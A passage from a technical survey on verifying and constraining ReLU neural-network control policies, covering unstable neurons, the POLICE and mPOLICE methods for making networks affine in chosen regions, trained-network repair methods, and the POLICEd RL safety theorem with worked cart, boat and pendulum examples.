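t + max(z − t, 0) − max(t − z, 0),

which always equals z but contains two units that switch at z = t. The policy behaves exactly as before and has the same distinct affine pieces, yet it is harder to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances in this benchmark, or 78%, well below its 95% on the main track. By 2026 it solved all 120 in a new set, so better algorithms can absorb some of the extra difficulty.

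The number of unstable neurons is still only a rough predictor of how hard a property is to verify. The verifier may never need to split a neuron with a tiny gap or a tiny outgoing weight, and loose bounds are enough to prove a property that holds by a wide margin.

If unstable neurons make checking slow, training could try to avoid them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tested this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). They computed bounds on every neuron's z over the small region around each training image, and added a penalty that pushes the lower and upper bounds towards the same sign. The penalty made exact verification 4 to 13 times faster on image classifiers that they had already made sparse. A heavier penalty leaves fewer unstable neurons but gives the network less freedom to fit the data.

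More recent classifiers give a sense of the price. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to have tight bounds, along with the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Four of them classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Provably robust accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
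| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on the same photographs, so the loss in accuracy is large, although part of it comes from making the network robust rather than easier to check. At the smaller perturbation, the wide network was slightly more accurate, but its verification timed out more than twice as often. These figures come from image recognition, where training has to constrain the network's behavior around every possible image. A control policy may need this only in the states leading up to a constraint, so its loss in performance could be much smaller.

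Restricting the network in a chosen region guarantees that it has no unstable neurons there, whereas a penalty only encourages this.

### Many time steps

Most of the instances above concern a single evaluation of the network, but closed-loop safety depends on many evaluations in a row. So although verifiers now settle each of ACAS Xu's output conditions within two minutes, Bak and Tran needed a separate analysis to find the system's collisions.

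The direct approach chains T copies of the policy and the system into one function and verifies that function. The number of unstable neurons grows with each step. If each step has 10, a single step has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, but twenty steps have up to 2²⁰⁰. Pruning removes most of these cases in practice, but it becomes less effective as the chain gets longer because loose bounds in the early steps widen the computed ranges of every later neuron.

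Another approach encloses the possible states in a box after each step and starts the next step from that box. This avoids the long chain, but the overestimates compound. Suppose the closed loop oscillates, so that each step rotates the state (p, v) by 45 degrees in suitable units. After eight steps every state is back where it started. But the smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so after eight steps the computed box is 16 times too wide. The verifier may then report a possible collision when none can happen. Shapes that fit more tightly than boxes reduce the problem, and splitting the set of initial states reduces it further, though this takes more computation.

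Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid the chain by replacing a question about all future times with a condition on one step, or on one instant in continuous time. But someone has to find a suitable function, and the condition must hold throughout a region, including at states the system would never reach. A buffer in front of a constraint involves the same trade-off, but the affine policy makes the condition easier to test.

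### When a restricted region would save work

Neither the benchmarks described in the two competition reports nor the barrier-function experiments include both a restricted policy and an unrestricted one trained for the same task. A fair comparison would check the same property over the same region for both policies with a current verifier, and would count the extra training time and any lost reward against the restriction. Without such a comparison, a rule of thumb has to be based on what makes verification slow.

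Restricting a policy would save little if a verifier can already check it quickly, so it makes sense to run one on the ordinary policy first. Computing bounds takes little time and gives an upper limit on the number of unstable neurons in the region. If there are none, the corner test applies at once. If there are a few dozen at most, or if the network has no more than about six inputs and the question concerns a single step, branch and bound will probably finish within minutes.

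The case for restricting the network is stronger when the verifier runs out of time because hundreds of neurons remain unstable in a region that the engineer cannot shrink. It is also stronger when the check must be repeated, for instance after every training update, since even a one-minute check takes almost seven days over 10,000 updates. A third reason for a restriction arises when engineers can simulate or measure a system but cannot write down its dynamics. A verifier needs a formula or a network for the dynamics to check the closed loop, whereas a corner test can use the measured response at a few states and a bound on how far the dynamics depart from an affine model.

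Restricting the network cannot remove difficulty that comes from the system itself. The cart-pole dynamics, for example, contain sines, cosines and squared velocities, and a verifier would still have to split the state space to bound these terms even if the policy were affine.

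## Making a network affine inside chosen regions

A ReLU network is affine throughout a region if it has no unstable neurons there. One way to make an unstable neuron stable is to move its kink, the point or surface where it switches, out of the region. Balestriero and LeCun's POLICE algorithm does this during training by changing only the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

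### The POLICE algorithm

The engineer chooses a polytope and lists its vertices. The vertices then pass through the network layer by layer, together with each batch of training data. At each unit, the program takes four steps:

1. Compute the unit's sums z₁, …, z_P at the P vertices.
2. Choose a side by majority vote. If z is positive at half of the vertices or more, the side is "on" (s = 1). Otherwise it is "off" (s = −1).
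3. Find the smallest shift that brings every vertex to that side, c = s · max(0, −s·z₁, …, −s·z_P).
4. Add c to the bias, and use the new bias to compute the unit's output for the vertices and the training data.

These outputs are the inputs to the next layer, where the same steps repeat. A final layer without ReLU needs no shift because it is already affine.

A unit with z = 2x − 0.5 on the segment [0, 1] has z = −0.5 and z = 1.5 at the two vertices. The vote is therefore a tie, which counts as "on". Adding a shift of 0.5 gives z = 2x and moves the kink from x = 0.25 to x = 0. The unit now outputs 2x on the whole segment.

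Each layer's shifts have to be computed from the values that the corrected previous layer outputs at the vertices. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes z = 1.7 − h, where h is the output of the first unit. With the old bias, h would be 0 and 1.5 at the vertices, so z would be positive at both and the second unit would seem to need no shift. With the new bias, h is 0 and 2, so z is 1.7 and −0.3, and the unit needs a shift of 0.3. Without that shift, a kink would remain at x = 0.85.

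The velocity-driven cart shows what this does to a policy. Its rule was

u = −1 + 4·max(p − 3, 0) − 8·max(p − 3.5, 0),

and it drove forward in the middle of the segment from p = 3 to p = 4. The first unit is already on there. The second has z = −0.5 and 0.5 at the ends, so it goes to "on" with a shift of 0.5, and the policy on the segment becomes u = 11 − 4p. This runs from −1 to −5, so the cart never moves forward and the corner test proves it. If the tie had gone to "off", the policy would have been u = 4p − 13, which reaches 3 m/s at p = 4 and fails the test. Balestriero and LeCun call the majority vote an arbitrary choice and suggest that the distances of the vertices from the kink could decide instead.

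The shift also changes the policy outside the segment, because a bias acts wherever its unit is on. Beyond p = 4, the action drops by 4 m/s, from 15 − 4p to 11 − 4p. POLICE therefore runs during training, when the other weights can still adapt.

Balestriero and LeCun also consider two simpler ideas. A program could use Ax + b inside the region and the network outside it, but the output would then usually jump at the border. Training could instead penalize the network for bending at sampled points in the region, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

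### Why the vertices are enough

The shifts depend only on the vertices, but they make the network affine throughout the polytope. Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025) prove this by induction over the layers in *mPOLICE*, which extends the algorithm.

In the first layer, z is an affine function of the input x. After the shift, s·(zᵢ + c) is at least zero at every vertex, so the corrected sums at the vertices are either all non-negative or all non-positive. By the averaging argument behind the corner test, the corrected sum has the same sign throughout the polytope. Each first-layer unit therefore outputs either its corrected sum or zero across the whole polytope.

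Suppose every unit up to some layer behaves this way, so that the outputs of that layer are affine functions of x on the polytope. The sum z of a unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant, so it is also affine in x, and the averaging argument applies again. By the last layer, the whole network is one affine function on the polytope.

Balestriero and LeCun's proof also covers only this direction, although their theorem claims the converse too. The converse is false because units can cancel, so POLICE can change a network that was already affine. On [−1, 1], for example, it would shift both units of max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) by 1, changing the output from x to (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x. The mistake does not affect the guarantee, and the network can still represent every affine function it could before, since other weights can produce x again.

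### Training with the shifts

POLICE recomputes the shifts for every batch, so the network stays affine in the region throughout training. The gradient passes through the shifts, and ordinary training methods work without modification. An engineer who wants a particular slope matrix A in the region can penalize the mismatch at a single point, because the slope is the same everywhere there.

The formula for c has two consequences for training. When a unit needs a shift, its stored bias b has no effect. With the side "on", for example, the corrected sum is

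w·x − min(w·v₁, …, w·v_P),

where w holds the unit's weights and v₁, …, v_P are the vertices as they arrive at its layer. The bias has cancelled out. In the example on [0, 1], every b between −2 and 0 gives the same corrected unit, 2x. The gradient with respect to b is therefore zero, and the kink stays pressed against the edge of the region until the weights change enough to release it.

A small update can also flip a vote. If z is −1, 0.1 and 1 at three vertices, the vote sets the unit to "on" with a shift of 1. If an update lowers the middle value to −0.1, the vote sets the unit to "off" with a shift of −1, and the unit's kink jumps from one side of the region to the other. The network remains affine in the region, but its output can change abruptly from one update to the next.

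Balestriero and LeCun timed a forward and backward pass with and without the shifts, averaging over 1,024 runs. Each batch had 1,024 training points, and the region was a simplex.

| Inputs | Layers | Units per layer | Time with POLICE (ms) | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 4.3 | 4.5× |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 7.7 | 5.7× |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 40.3 | 1.4× |
| 784 | 2 | 1,024 | 5.2 | 5.5× |
| 784 | 8 | 1,024 | 20.4 | 6.6× |
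| 3,072 | 6 | 4,096 | 202.2 | 3.9× |

The slow-down comes from processing the simplex's vertices and from additional operations in each layer. With 3,072 inputs, the simplex has 3,073 vertices, so the network processes about four times as many points as usual, which matches the slow-down of 3.9. With two inputs there are only three vertices, so most of the extra time must come from the additional operations, which take up a larger share of a small network's running time than of a large one's. Balestriero and LeCun describe their code as naive and expect better code to reduce this overhead. Control policies usually resemble the small networks in the first two rows, but in reinforcement learning the simulator also takes time, and POLICE does not slow it down.

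After training, the program runs the vertices through the network once more and adds the final shifts to the stored biases. The result is an ordinary network of the original size, so the restriction adds no overhead at run time.

### Several regions at once

A robot may have to avoid several obstacles, each with its own buffer. If POLICE is applied to the vertices of two regions together, both regions get the same activation pattern. The inputs with a given pattern form a convex set, so the network is affine on the regions' convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both.

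Suppose the cart's track has a wall at each end, with buffers at [−4, −3] and [3, 4]. Their convex hull is the entire track from −4 to 4. A single affine policy, such as u = −p/3, can push the cart away from both walls, but the network must then use that same policy everywhere between them. Adding a third region may make the task impossible. For example, no affine function can keep the action at least 1 in both buffers and at most −1 around p = 0, because its value at 0 is the average of its values at −3.5 and 3.5, so it must be at least 1 there too.

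When regions are processed one after another, the shifts for the second can move kinks back into the first, so Ataei and colleagues' method, mPOLICE, gives each region its own pattern. Finding the best patterns and weights together is NP-hard, so mPOLICE first chooses a side for each unit in each region, either by majority vote or from the average of z over the region's vertices. If two regions get identical patterns, it flips a few units for one of them, often those whose sums are closest to zero.

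The next step is to make the network match the chosen patterns, but shifting biases may not be enough. Ataei and colleagues take a unit z = wx + b with w > 0 that should be on for [0, 1] and off for [2, 3]. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second requires 3w + b ≤ 0, so no bias satisfies both. The opposite assignment, off for [0, 1] and on for [2, 3], works with b = −1.5w. In the plane, however, some units cannot separate two regions with any bias. If a unit switches along a horizontal line, no bias puts two side-by-side squares on opposite sides of that line.

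mPOLICE therefore changes the weights as well. In each layer it solves a quadratic program, which minimizes a sum of squares under linear inequalities. The program minimizes

‖Δw‖² + (Δb)²

subject to s·((w + Δw)·v + b + Δb) ≥ δ at every vertex v of every region, where s is the side chosen for the unit in that region and δ ≥ 0 is a safety margin.

For a unit that starts as z = x, with "on" for [0, 1], "off" for [2, 3] and δ = 0.1, the solution is z = 0.3 − 0.2x. It equals 0.1 at x = 1 and −0.1 at x = 2, so the kink lies midway between the regions. With δ = 0, the solution would be a weight and bias of zero, which satisfy every inequality but make the unit output zero everywhere. Ataei and colleagues allow a margin of zero, but in this example it must be positive.

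Some choices of which units are on or off in each region cannot be achieved with any weights. For example, if three regions lie along a line, a first-layer unit cannot be on in the outer two and off in the middle one, because it switches at most once along the line.

The guarantee also differs from that of POLICE in its timing, because Ataei and colleagues apply the correction only at intervals. They applied it every 50 epochs in a regression task (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and after every epoch from the 30th on in a classification task. Between corrections, an ordinary update can push a kink back into a region, so training has to end with a correction. To make the outputs satisfy an inequality up to a tolerance, they penalize violations at the vertices. The last correction can change those outputs, so the corner test has to come after it.

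In the classification and regression tasks, the corrections lengthened training by about 5 to 25%. In another test, a network learned the sine function with requirements on two intervals. Initial training took 46.9 seconds, and the stage with corrections took another 14.1 seconds, or 23% of the total. The time for one correction rose roughly in proportion to the number of vertices, but much faster with the network's depth and width. These tests went up to 64 vertices, 64 units per layer and eight layers, so they give little indication of how long a correction would take in a large network. As with POLICE, the trained network takes no longer to run.

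Several regions can also approximate a shape that is not convex, such as an L-shaped buffer around the corner of a building. Ataei and colleagues placed two squares with a gap between them of at most ten times machine precision, the relative size of a rounding error. This gap is about 10⁻⁶ in single precision for coordinates near 1. The network computed a different affine function on each square, and the gap became the border between two linear regions. The proof does not cover the gap, but the output there differs very little from its values on either side unless the network is extremely steep. The margin δ has to shrink along with the gap, because a unit that separates the squares must go from δ to −δ within it. With δ = 0.1 and a gap of 10⁻⁶, the unit's slope would have to be at least 200,000.

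### Repairing a network that is already trained

POLICE and mPOLICE both have to be applied during training. Engineers who find a fault in a trained network may not have the original data, and retraining can introduce new faults. Several methods correct a trained network in a chosen region instead, and they differ in what they leave unchanged elsewhere.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses two copies of the network's weights. The first copy determines which units are on, and the second computes the output with those units on. The repair changes only the second copy, so it doesn't affect which units are on. The output therefore depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy, and a linear program can find the smallest change to that layer that meets the requirement. The method splits the region into its existing linear pieces, rather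 than making the whole region affine, and imposes the requirement at the corners of each piece. The pieces have to be listed first, and the program that lists them handles only one- and two-dimensional regions.

One test used an ACAS Xu network with five inputs. Repairing ten flat slices that contained violations took 21 seconds. The repaired network still handled all 5,466 sampled inputs that the original had handled correctly, and the repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the slices. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the faulty inputs, caused errors on 650 of the inputs that had been handled correctly. The proof for the repair applies only to the slices.

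The borders between linear pieces stay where they were, but the output can change anywhere and can become discontinuous. Suppose a repair to the original cart policy changes the second unit's value from p − 3.5 to p − 3.25 while its switch stays at 3.5. The unit then jumps from 0 to 0.25 as the cart passes 3.5, and the action drops by 2 m/s.

A patch can avoid such jumps and keep distant outputs exactly as they were. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add a small network h for each faulty linear piece. First, a linear program finds the smallest affine correction q(x) that fixes the piece. A second function, g(x), equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 within a short distance of it. The patch is

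h(x) = max(q(x) + K·g(x) − K, 0) − max(−q(x) + K·g(x) − K, 0),

where K is an upper bound on |q|. On the piece g = 1, so h = max(q, 0) − max(−q, 0) = q. Where g = 0, both terms are zero and the patch has no effect.

The original cart policy has two faulty pieces. Adding 6 − 2p for p between 3 and 3.5, and 2p − 8 for p between 3.5 and 4, lowers the peak action from 1 to 0, so the cart no longer moves forward. The policy still has two pieces on the segment. Patches could also turn both pieces into the same affine function, but on a larger network this would again require listing every piece.

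Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, the output stays the same on every linear piece that doesn't touch the repaired one. Neighbouring pieces change only in a thin strip, and a neighbour that met the requirement still meets it. They tested the method on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs, and repaired 87 faulty pieces in 2.5 seconds. None of 79 correct pieces in a mirror-image scenario became faulty, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. The same repair with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered accuracy to 85.6%.

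Patching makes the network larger. On HCAS each patch added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000, but the growth can be far greater. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) used Fu and Li's program to repair 500 pieces of a digit classifier. The network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image. They also describe cases in which the program returns an incorrect repair. For example, when two neighbouring pieces have different requirements, their patches can interfere at the shared border.

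APRNN, by Tao and colleagues, is the method most similar to POLICE, because it makes the trained network affine on each chosen polytope. It picks a reference point for each polytope, finds which units are active there, and requires the same units to be active at every vertex. It then solves for the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. No two of these unknowns are multiplied together, so a linear program can find a solution that changes the weights and outputs as little as possible. APRNN repeats the procedure to adjust several layers.

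One APRNN example is a network with a unit max(x − 2, 0), whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 on [1.5, 3]. Repairing only the endpoints gives acceptable values of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the output reaches 0.532 at x = 2. APRNN first changes the unit to max(0.75x − 2.25, 0), which moves its kink to the endpoint x = 3. A second linear program then adjusts the output layer, so that the final output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4. The same two steps also repair a second segment, [−1.5, −0.5], which has a different activation pattern. APRNN could therefore distinguish regions by their activation patterns two years before mPOLICE, although it does not require the patterns to differ.

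APRNN repaired the ACAS Xu network on 24 five-dimensional boxes in 56 seconds. The repair also removed all 169,625 sampled violations outside the boxes. But of about 284 million sampled inputs that had satisfied the safety requirements, 0.60% (roughly 1.7 million) now violated them. In a larger test, Tao and colleagues divided the whole valid input space into 27,600 simplices and repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds, which left no valid inputs outside the repaired regions where new violations could appear.

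| Method | Inside the region | Outside the region | Always continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICE | One affine function | Output can change anywhere | Yes |
| Two copies of the weights | Same pieces, new values | Borders of pieces stay, output can change | No |
| Patch networks | Same pieces, a correction on each faulty one | Output changes only in a thin strip | Yes |
| APRNN | One affine function | Output can change anywhere | Yes |

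A repair can also avoid listing pieces or vertices. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple method that computes a box containing every value that can reach the final layer, then looks for new final-layer weights that meet the requirement on the whole box. The guarantee is sound, but the box includes values that never occur, so the method may fail to find a repair that exists.

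All of these methods correct the network's output, but proving the closed loop safe takes a separate argument. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a policy already proved safe with a barrier function and consider what happens when a new obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle and first use a linear program to try to repair only the barrier function inside it. If that fails, they adjust the policy and the barrier function together, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box. The policy stays the same outside the box but may jump at the border, so the proof includes conditions on every step that enters or leaves the box.

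The method succeeded for all five new obstacles in four benchmarks, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it worked it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals, which were not required to avoid the new obstacles.

### How the guarantee can fail in practice

The proof behind POLICE assumes units with straight pieces, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope instead of zero when off) or the absolute value. Many control policies use tanh, whose graph has no straight stretch, so no bias can make a tanh unit affine on a region. Balestriero and LeCun leave smooth units to future work. Some curved functions, such as Hardswish, have straight parts. Hardswish equals 0 below −3 and z above 3, and APRNN moves all the vertices of a polytope onto one of these parts. Softplus, ln(1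 + eᶻ), is only nearly straight, differing from z by less than 0.00005 when z is above 10. A corner test could allow for this error, but the network would not be exactly affine.

Output clipping adds kinks after the last layer. Suppose the cart uses the corrected policy u = 11 − 4p, but its motor cannot exceed 2 m/s in either direction. At p = 4 the network outputs −5 but the cart moves at only −2, because clipping puts a kink in the actual action at p = 3.25. If the cart had to retreat at 3 m/s or more at p = 4, the network's output would pass the test even though the cart moved too slowly. Checking the motor's limits at the vertices too would catch this. An affine function takes its largest and smallest values over the region at the vertices, so if the motor can deliver the action at every vertex, it never clips an action inside the region.

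Rescaling the input can cause a similar error. Training programs often rescale each state variable using its running average and spread. This map is affine, so it keeps the policy affine in the chosen region, but the region's vertices need the same rescaling. If the averages change after the last correction, the affine region no longer covers the intended states.

Rounding matters most for vertices at the kink, z = 0. Whenever POLICE shifts a unit, at least one vertex ends up exactly there, and a rounding error can put it on the wrong side. The effect on the output is tiny, since max(z, 0) and z differ by only 10⁻⁷ when z = −10⁻⁷, although later weights can magnify the difference. A program that compares activation patterns may still report that the region contains a kink, and a requirement that holds with no margin may be slightly violated. A small positive margin in the shift, like mPOLICE's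 δ, keeps the vertices away from the kink, and a corner test with some slack allows for the remaining error.

The easiest mistake is to save the network without its final shifts. During training, POLICE computes the shifts on the fly and leaves the stored biases unchanged. If an engineer loads those biases into an ordinary network, the restriction disappears. The cart would return to its original policy and drive forward at 1 m/s at p = 3.5, even though every test during training had shown it moving backward. Running the vertices through the saved network and comparing their activation patterns reveals the error. This check needs only the final weights, so it also catches bugs in the training code.

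## Turning an affine region into a safety test

A safety proof has to combine the affine policy with the system's dynamics, which may be nonlinear. *POLICEd RL* gives a test at the buffer's vertices that doesn't require a formula for the dynamics.

### The line, the buffer and ε

The state s changes at the rate ṡ = f(s, u), where u is the action and f is continuous. An engineer can evaluate f by running a simulator or the robot itself. The states lie in a polytope S, and the allowed actions lie in a bounded convex set U. The constraint is a single affine inequality,

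Cs ≤ d,

where C is a row of coefficients and d is a number. For a cart with state (p, v) that must not pass p = 4, C is [1 0] and d is 4. The drift is the rate at which Cs changes, C f(s, u). Positive drift carries the state towards the line Cs = d.

The buffer of width r is the set of states in S with d − r ≤ Cs ≤ d. It is the part of the polytope S between two parallel planes, so it is also a polytope. POLICE makes the policy affine there, so u = Ds + e for some matrix D and vector e. If the dynamics were affine too, the drift would be an affine function of the state, and the corner test would determine the drift's sign everywhere in the buffer.

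Most real dynamics curve, and ε bounds how much. A number ε ≥ 0 is an approximation measure if there are matrices A and B and a vector c with

|C f(s, u) − C(As + Bu + c)| ≤ ε

for every s in the buffer and every u in U. Only the drift appears in this inequality, so nonlinear motion parallel to the line does not increase ε. Any number larger than a valid ε is also valid.

### The theorem

If the drift is at most −2ε at every vertex of the buffer, then no trajectory that starts with Cs < d and stays in S ever reaches the line. The proof goes from the system to the affine model and back:

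1. At each vertex, the model's drift differs from the true drift by at most ε, so it is at most −2ε + ε = −ε.
2. With u = Ds + e, the model's drift is C(A + BD)s + C(Be + c), which is affine in s. By the averaging argument, it is at most −ε throughout the buffer.
3. At any state in the buffer, the true drift exceeds the model's by at most ε, so it is at most −ε + ε = 0.

Suppose a trajectory reached the line. It would have to cross the buffer first, or start inside it, and Cs would have to rise along the way. The drift would then be positive at some moment inside the buffer, which contradicts step 3.

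An example shows why the margin is 2ε. A boat must not pass the line p = 4, and q is its position along the line, from 0 to 1. The policy sets the boat's speed u towards the line, and a current adds −0.5 cos(2πq) m/s, which pushes the boat back at both ends of the line and forward in the middle. Modelling the current as zero everywhere gives a worst-case error of 0.5 m/s, and no affine model does better, so ε = 0.5.

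All the buffer's corners are at q = 0 or q = 1. A policy with constant u = 0.4 gives a drift of −0.1 at every corner, so it would pass a test that only required negative drift there. But the drift halfway along the line is 0.9, and the boat crosses. The theorem requires a drift of at most −1 at the corners, which means u ≤ −0.5. At u = −0.5, the drift halfway along is zero and the boat stays still there. A smaller margin would not be safe in general.

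The test can also reject safe policies. If the current runs the other way, forward at the ends and back in the middle, then u = −0.5 is safe everywhere, but the test requires u ≤ −1.5. An engineer who has fitted A, B and c can avoid this by starting from step 2 and requiring the model's drift to be at most −ε at the vertices. In the boat example, this model test accepts u = −0.5 for both currents. Every policy that passes the −2ε test also passes the model test, so the model test is better whenever the fitted model is available.

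### Systems that move in steps

Simulators and digital controllers work in time steps. In the discrete version of the theorem, the next state is s′ = s + f(s, u)δt, where δt is the length of a step, and two conditions replace the one above:

- At every vertex of the buffer, C(s′ − s) ≤ −2εδt.
- No step from a safe state raises Cs by more than r.

Suppose a step went from a safe state to one with Cs′ ≥ d. By the second condition, the step started at Cs ≥ d − r, inside the buffer. But by the first condition and the same argument as before, Cs cannot rise from there, so no such step exists. Without the second condition, the state could jump over the buffer.

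In continuous time any positive width is enough, so r matters only because the system is checked in discrete steps. Shorter steps allow a narrower buffer. They usually also lower ε, because smooth dynamics are closer to affine over a shorter distance. The discrete theorem covers only the states at the ends of steps, so a robot that holds each action for a whole step could cross the line and return within that step. Placing the line earlier by the farthest distance the system can travel in one step removes this risk.

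In the paper's worked example, a point in the unit square moves by s′ = s + 0.1u, where both components of u lie between −1 and 1. The obstacle is the segment from (0.4, 0.7) to (1, 0.7), so C = [0 1] and d = 0.7. The target is beyond it at (0.9, 0.9). A step changes the height s₂ by 0.1u₂, which is at most 0.1, so r = 0.1 and the buffer has corners (0.4, 0.6), (1, 0.6), (1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.7).

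The printed derivation of r has a stray −s₂ term. It gives the change in height as 0.1(−s₂ + u₂) instead of 0.1u₂. Both are at most 0.1, so r is still correct, but using the printed formula for the vertex test would give the wrong answer. At a height of 0.6, an upward action of 0.6 raises the point by 0.06, but the printed formula gives no change.

The dynamics are affine, so ε = 0 and the test is whether u₂ ≤ 0 at the four corners. For example, the policy u = (−1, 0.6 − s₂) passes. It moves the point left beneath the obstacle until the point leaves the buffer. The unrestricted part of the policy can then steer the point upwards.

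The theorem doesn't fully cover this example, because it assumes that the buffer spans the whole state space along the line. Here the buffer stops at s₁ = 0.4, so a step that starts to its left can cross the obstacle. For example, the action (1, 1) moves the point from (0.39, 0.62), just outside the buffer, through the obstacle to (0.49, 0.72). Extending the buffer to s₁ = 0.3 fixes this, since no step from further left can get past the obstacle's end. The paper also relies on the reward to prevent crossings from above, arguing that training a policy to reach the target gives it no incentive to make them.

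### The pendulum's missing margin

In the paper's second example, a motor pushes a cart with a pole hinged on top. The state is the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ from vertical, and their velocities. The constraint is θ̇ ≤ 0 while θ is between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, so a pole leaning this far must not lean further. The buffer covers θ̇ from −r to 0, with r ≈ 1.03 rad/s, cart positions within 0.9 of the centre, and cart speeds up to 1.

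The fitted model gives ε ≈ 0.7. The theorem therefore requires an angular acceleration of at most −1.4 rad/s² at every vertex, which is a drop in θ̇ of at least 0.028 rad/s per 0.02-second step.

It is unclear whether the experiment used this margin. The general algorithm trains until the vertices satisfy the condition with 2ε, but the pendulum section writes the condition as θ̈ ≤ 0. In his summary, Bouvier reports the share of the buffer with a drift of at most −2ε, then also writes the condition as θ̈ ≤ 0. This inequality could be the conclusion for the whole buffer, which is correct, or the test the program applied at the vertices, which would be too weak. If the drift is only known to be at most 0 at the vertices, the proof allows a drift of up to 2ε = 1.4 rad/s² in the direction of the fall inside the buffer.

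The policy could probably have passed the stricter test. A rise of 1.03 rad/s in one step corresponds to about 51 rad/s², so an extra 1.4 rad/s² is small if the motor can push about as hard in the opposite direction. Anyone with the trained weights could check this by simulating one step from each of the buffer's 16 vertices.

The paper also overstates what follows from the test, concluding that a pole starting with θ̇ < 0 never reaches θ̇ ≥ 0. This can hold only within the buffer's range of angles and cart states. A pole that keeps swinging back soon passes below 0.1 radians, where the policy is unrestricted, and there it must stop or it will fall the other way. The theorem also does not cover a pole that is still falling when it reaches 0.1 radians, because it has θ̇ > 0 and already violates the constraint. Poles usually fall this way, and preventing it requires a constraint on the angle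 itself.

### Does a safe affine policy exist?

Before training, an engineer can check whether any affine policy would be safe in the buffer. *POLICEd RL* formulates this as a linear program, with the entries of D and e as the unknowns. At every vertex v they must satisfy

C((A + BD)v + Be + c) ≤ −ε and Dv + e ∈ U.

The second condition keeps the action within its limits throughout the buffer, because U is convex. When U is a polytope, both conditions are linear inequalities. The pendulum problem has five unknowns and 48 inequalities, which a computer can solve almost instantly.

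A policy that passes the −2ε test satisfies the program's first inequality, by step 1 of the proof. The converse is false. For the boat with the reversed current, u = −0.5 solves the program but fails the −2ε test. The paper is therefore wrong to describe solving this program as equivalent to finding a policy that satisfies the theorem. The mistake does not affect safety, because steps 2 and 3 need only the program's inequality.

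With a single constraint, the program reduces to one comparison. The action affects the model's drift only through CBu, so let u\* be the allowed action that makes CBu smallest, which is the hardest possible push away from the line. If any affine policy solves the program, the constant policy u = u\* does too. A solution therefore exists exactly when

max C(Av + c) + CBu\* ≤ −ε,

where the maximum is over the vertices. In other words, the hardest push must outweigh the worst drift without any action by at least ε. The boat must be able to reverse at 0.5 m/s, for example. A policy needs a nonzero slope D only to do something useful in the buffer besides retreating.

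If the comparison fails, it may still succeed with a narrower buffer or a better model. *POLICEd RL* warns that training may fail to find a safe policy even when the comparison succeeds.

When CB = 0, the action has no immediate effect on the drift. For example, if a cart's motor sets its acceleration, its position changes at the rate ṗ = v whatever the motor does. The drift is then positive at any corner with positive velocity, so no policy can pass the test. The relative degree is the number of times Cs must be differentiated before the action appears. For a position constraint on a cart, it is 1 if the motor sets the velocity and 2 if the motor sets the acceleration. When the relative degree is above 1, the test can succeed only if the system moves away from the line by itself throughout the buffer, so in practice the test is limited to constraints of relative degree 1.

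### Braking before the line

To handle inertia, Bouvier and colleagues use a buffer that also limits the speed of approach. Write y for the constrained quantity Cs and y_max for its limit. For relative degree 2, the buffer starts at y_min and includes the states with

0 ≤ ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y), where β = ẏ_max/(y_max − y_min).

Here ẏ_max is the top speed that the buffer covers at y_min. The permitted speed falls in a straight line to zero at the limit, so the buffer is a triangle in position and speed, combined with a polytope of values for the remaining state variables. At every vertex, the policy must satisfy the dissipation condition

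ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ,

where ε now bounds the error of an affine model of ÿ. The same three steps as before give ÿ + βẏ ≤ 0 throughout the buffer. The left side is the rate of change of ẏ + βy, so that sum can never rise there. On the sloping edge it equals βy_max. A trajectory that enters below this edge cannot reach it, and therefore cannot reach y_max.

For the accelerating cart, take a buffer from p = 3 to the line at p = 4, with a top speed of 1 m/s. Then β = 1, the corners (p, v) are (3, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 1), and ε = 0 because the dynamics are linear. The condition is u ≤ −v at the corners, which the policy u = −v satisfies with equality. With this policy, a cart that enters the buffer at 0.8 m/s slows gradually and approaches 3.8 m without reaching it.

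The two-unit cart policy is already affine on this triangle, where u = 7 − 2p − 2v. It fails the test because it accelerates the cart forward at 1 m/s² when p = 3 and the speed is zero. But under this policy, no cart that starts below the sloping edge crosses it, and even one that enters at the top speed stops near p = 3.6. The dissipation condition is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

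At the corner with the highest speed, the cart must brake at ẏ_max²/(y_max − y_min) or more, which is twice what steady braking over the same distance would need. For a given braking power, the buffer therefore covers entry speeds only up to about 71% of the highest speed from which the cart could stop in time.

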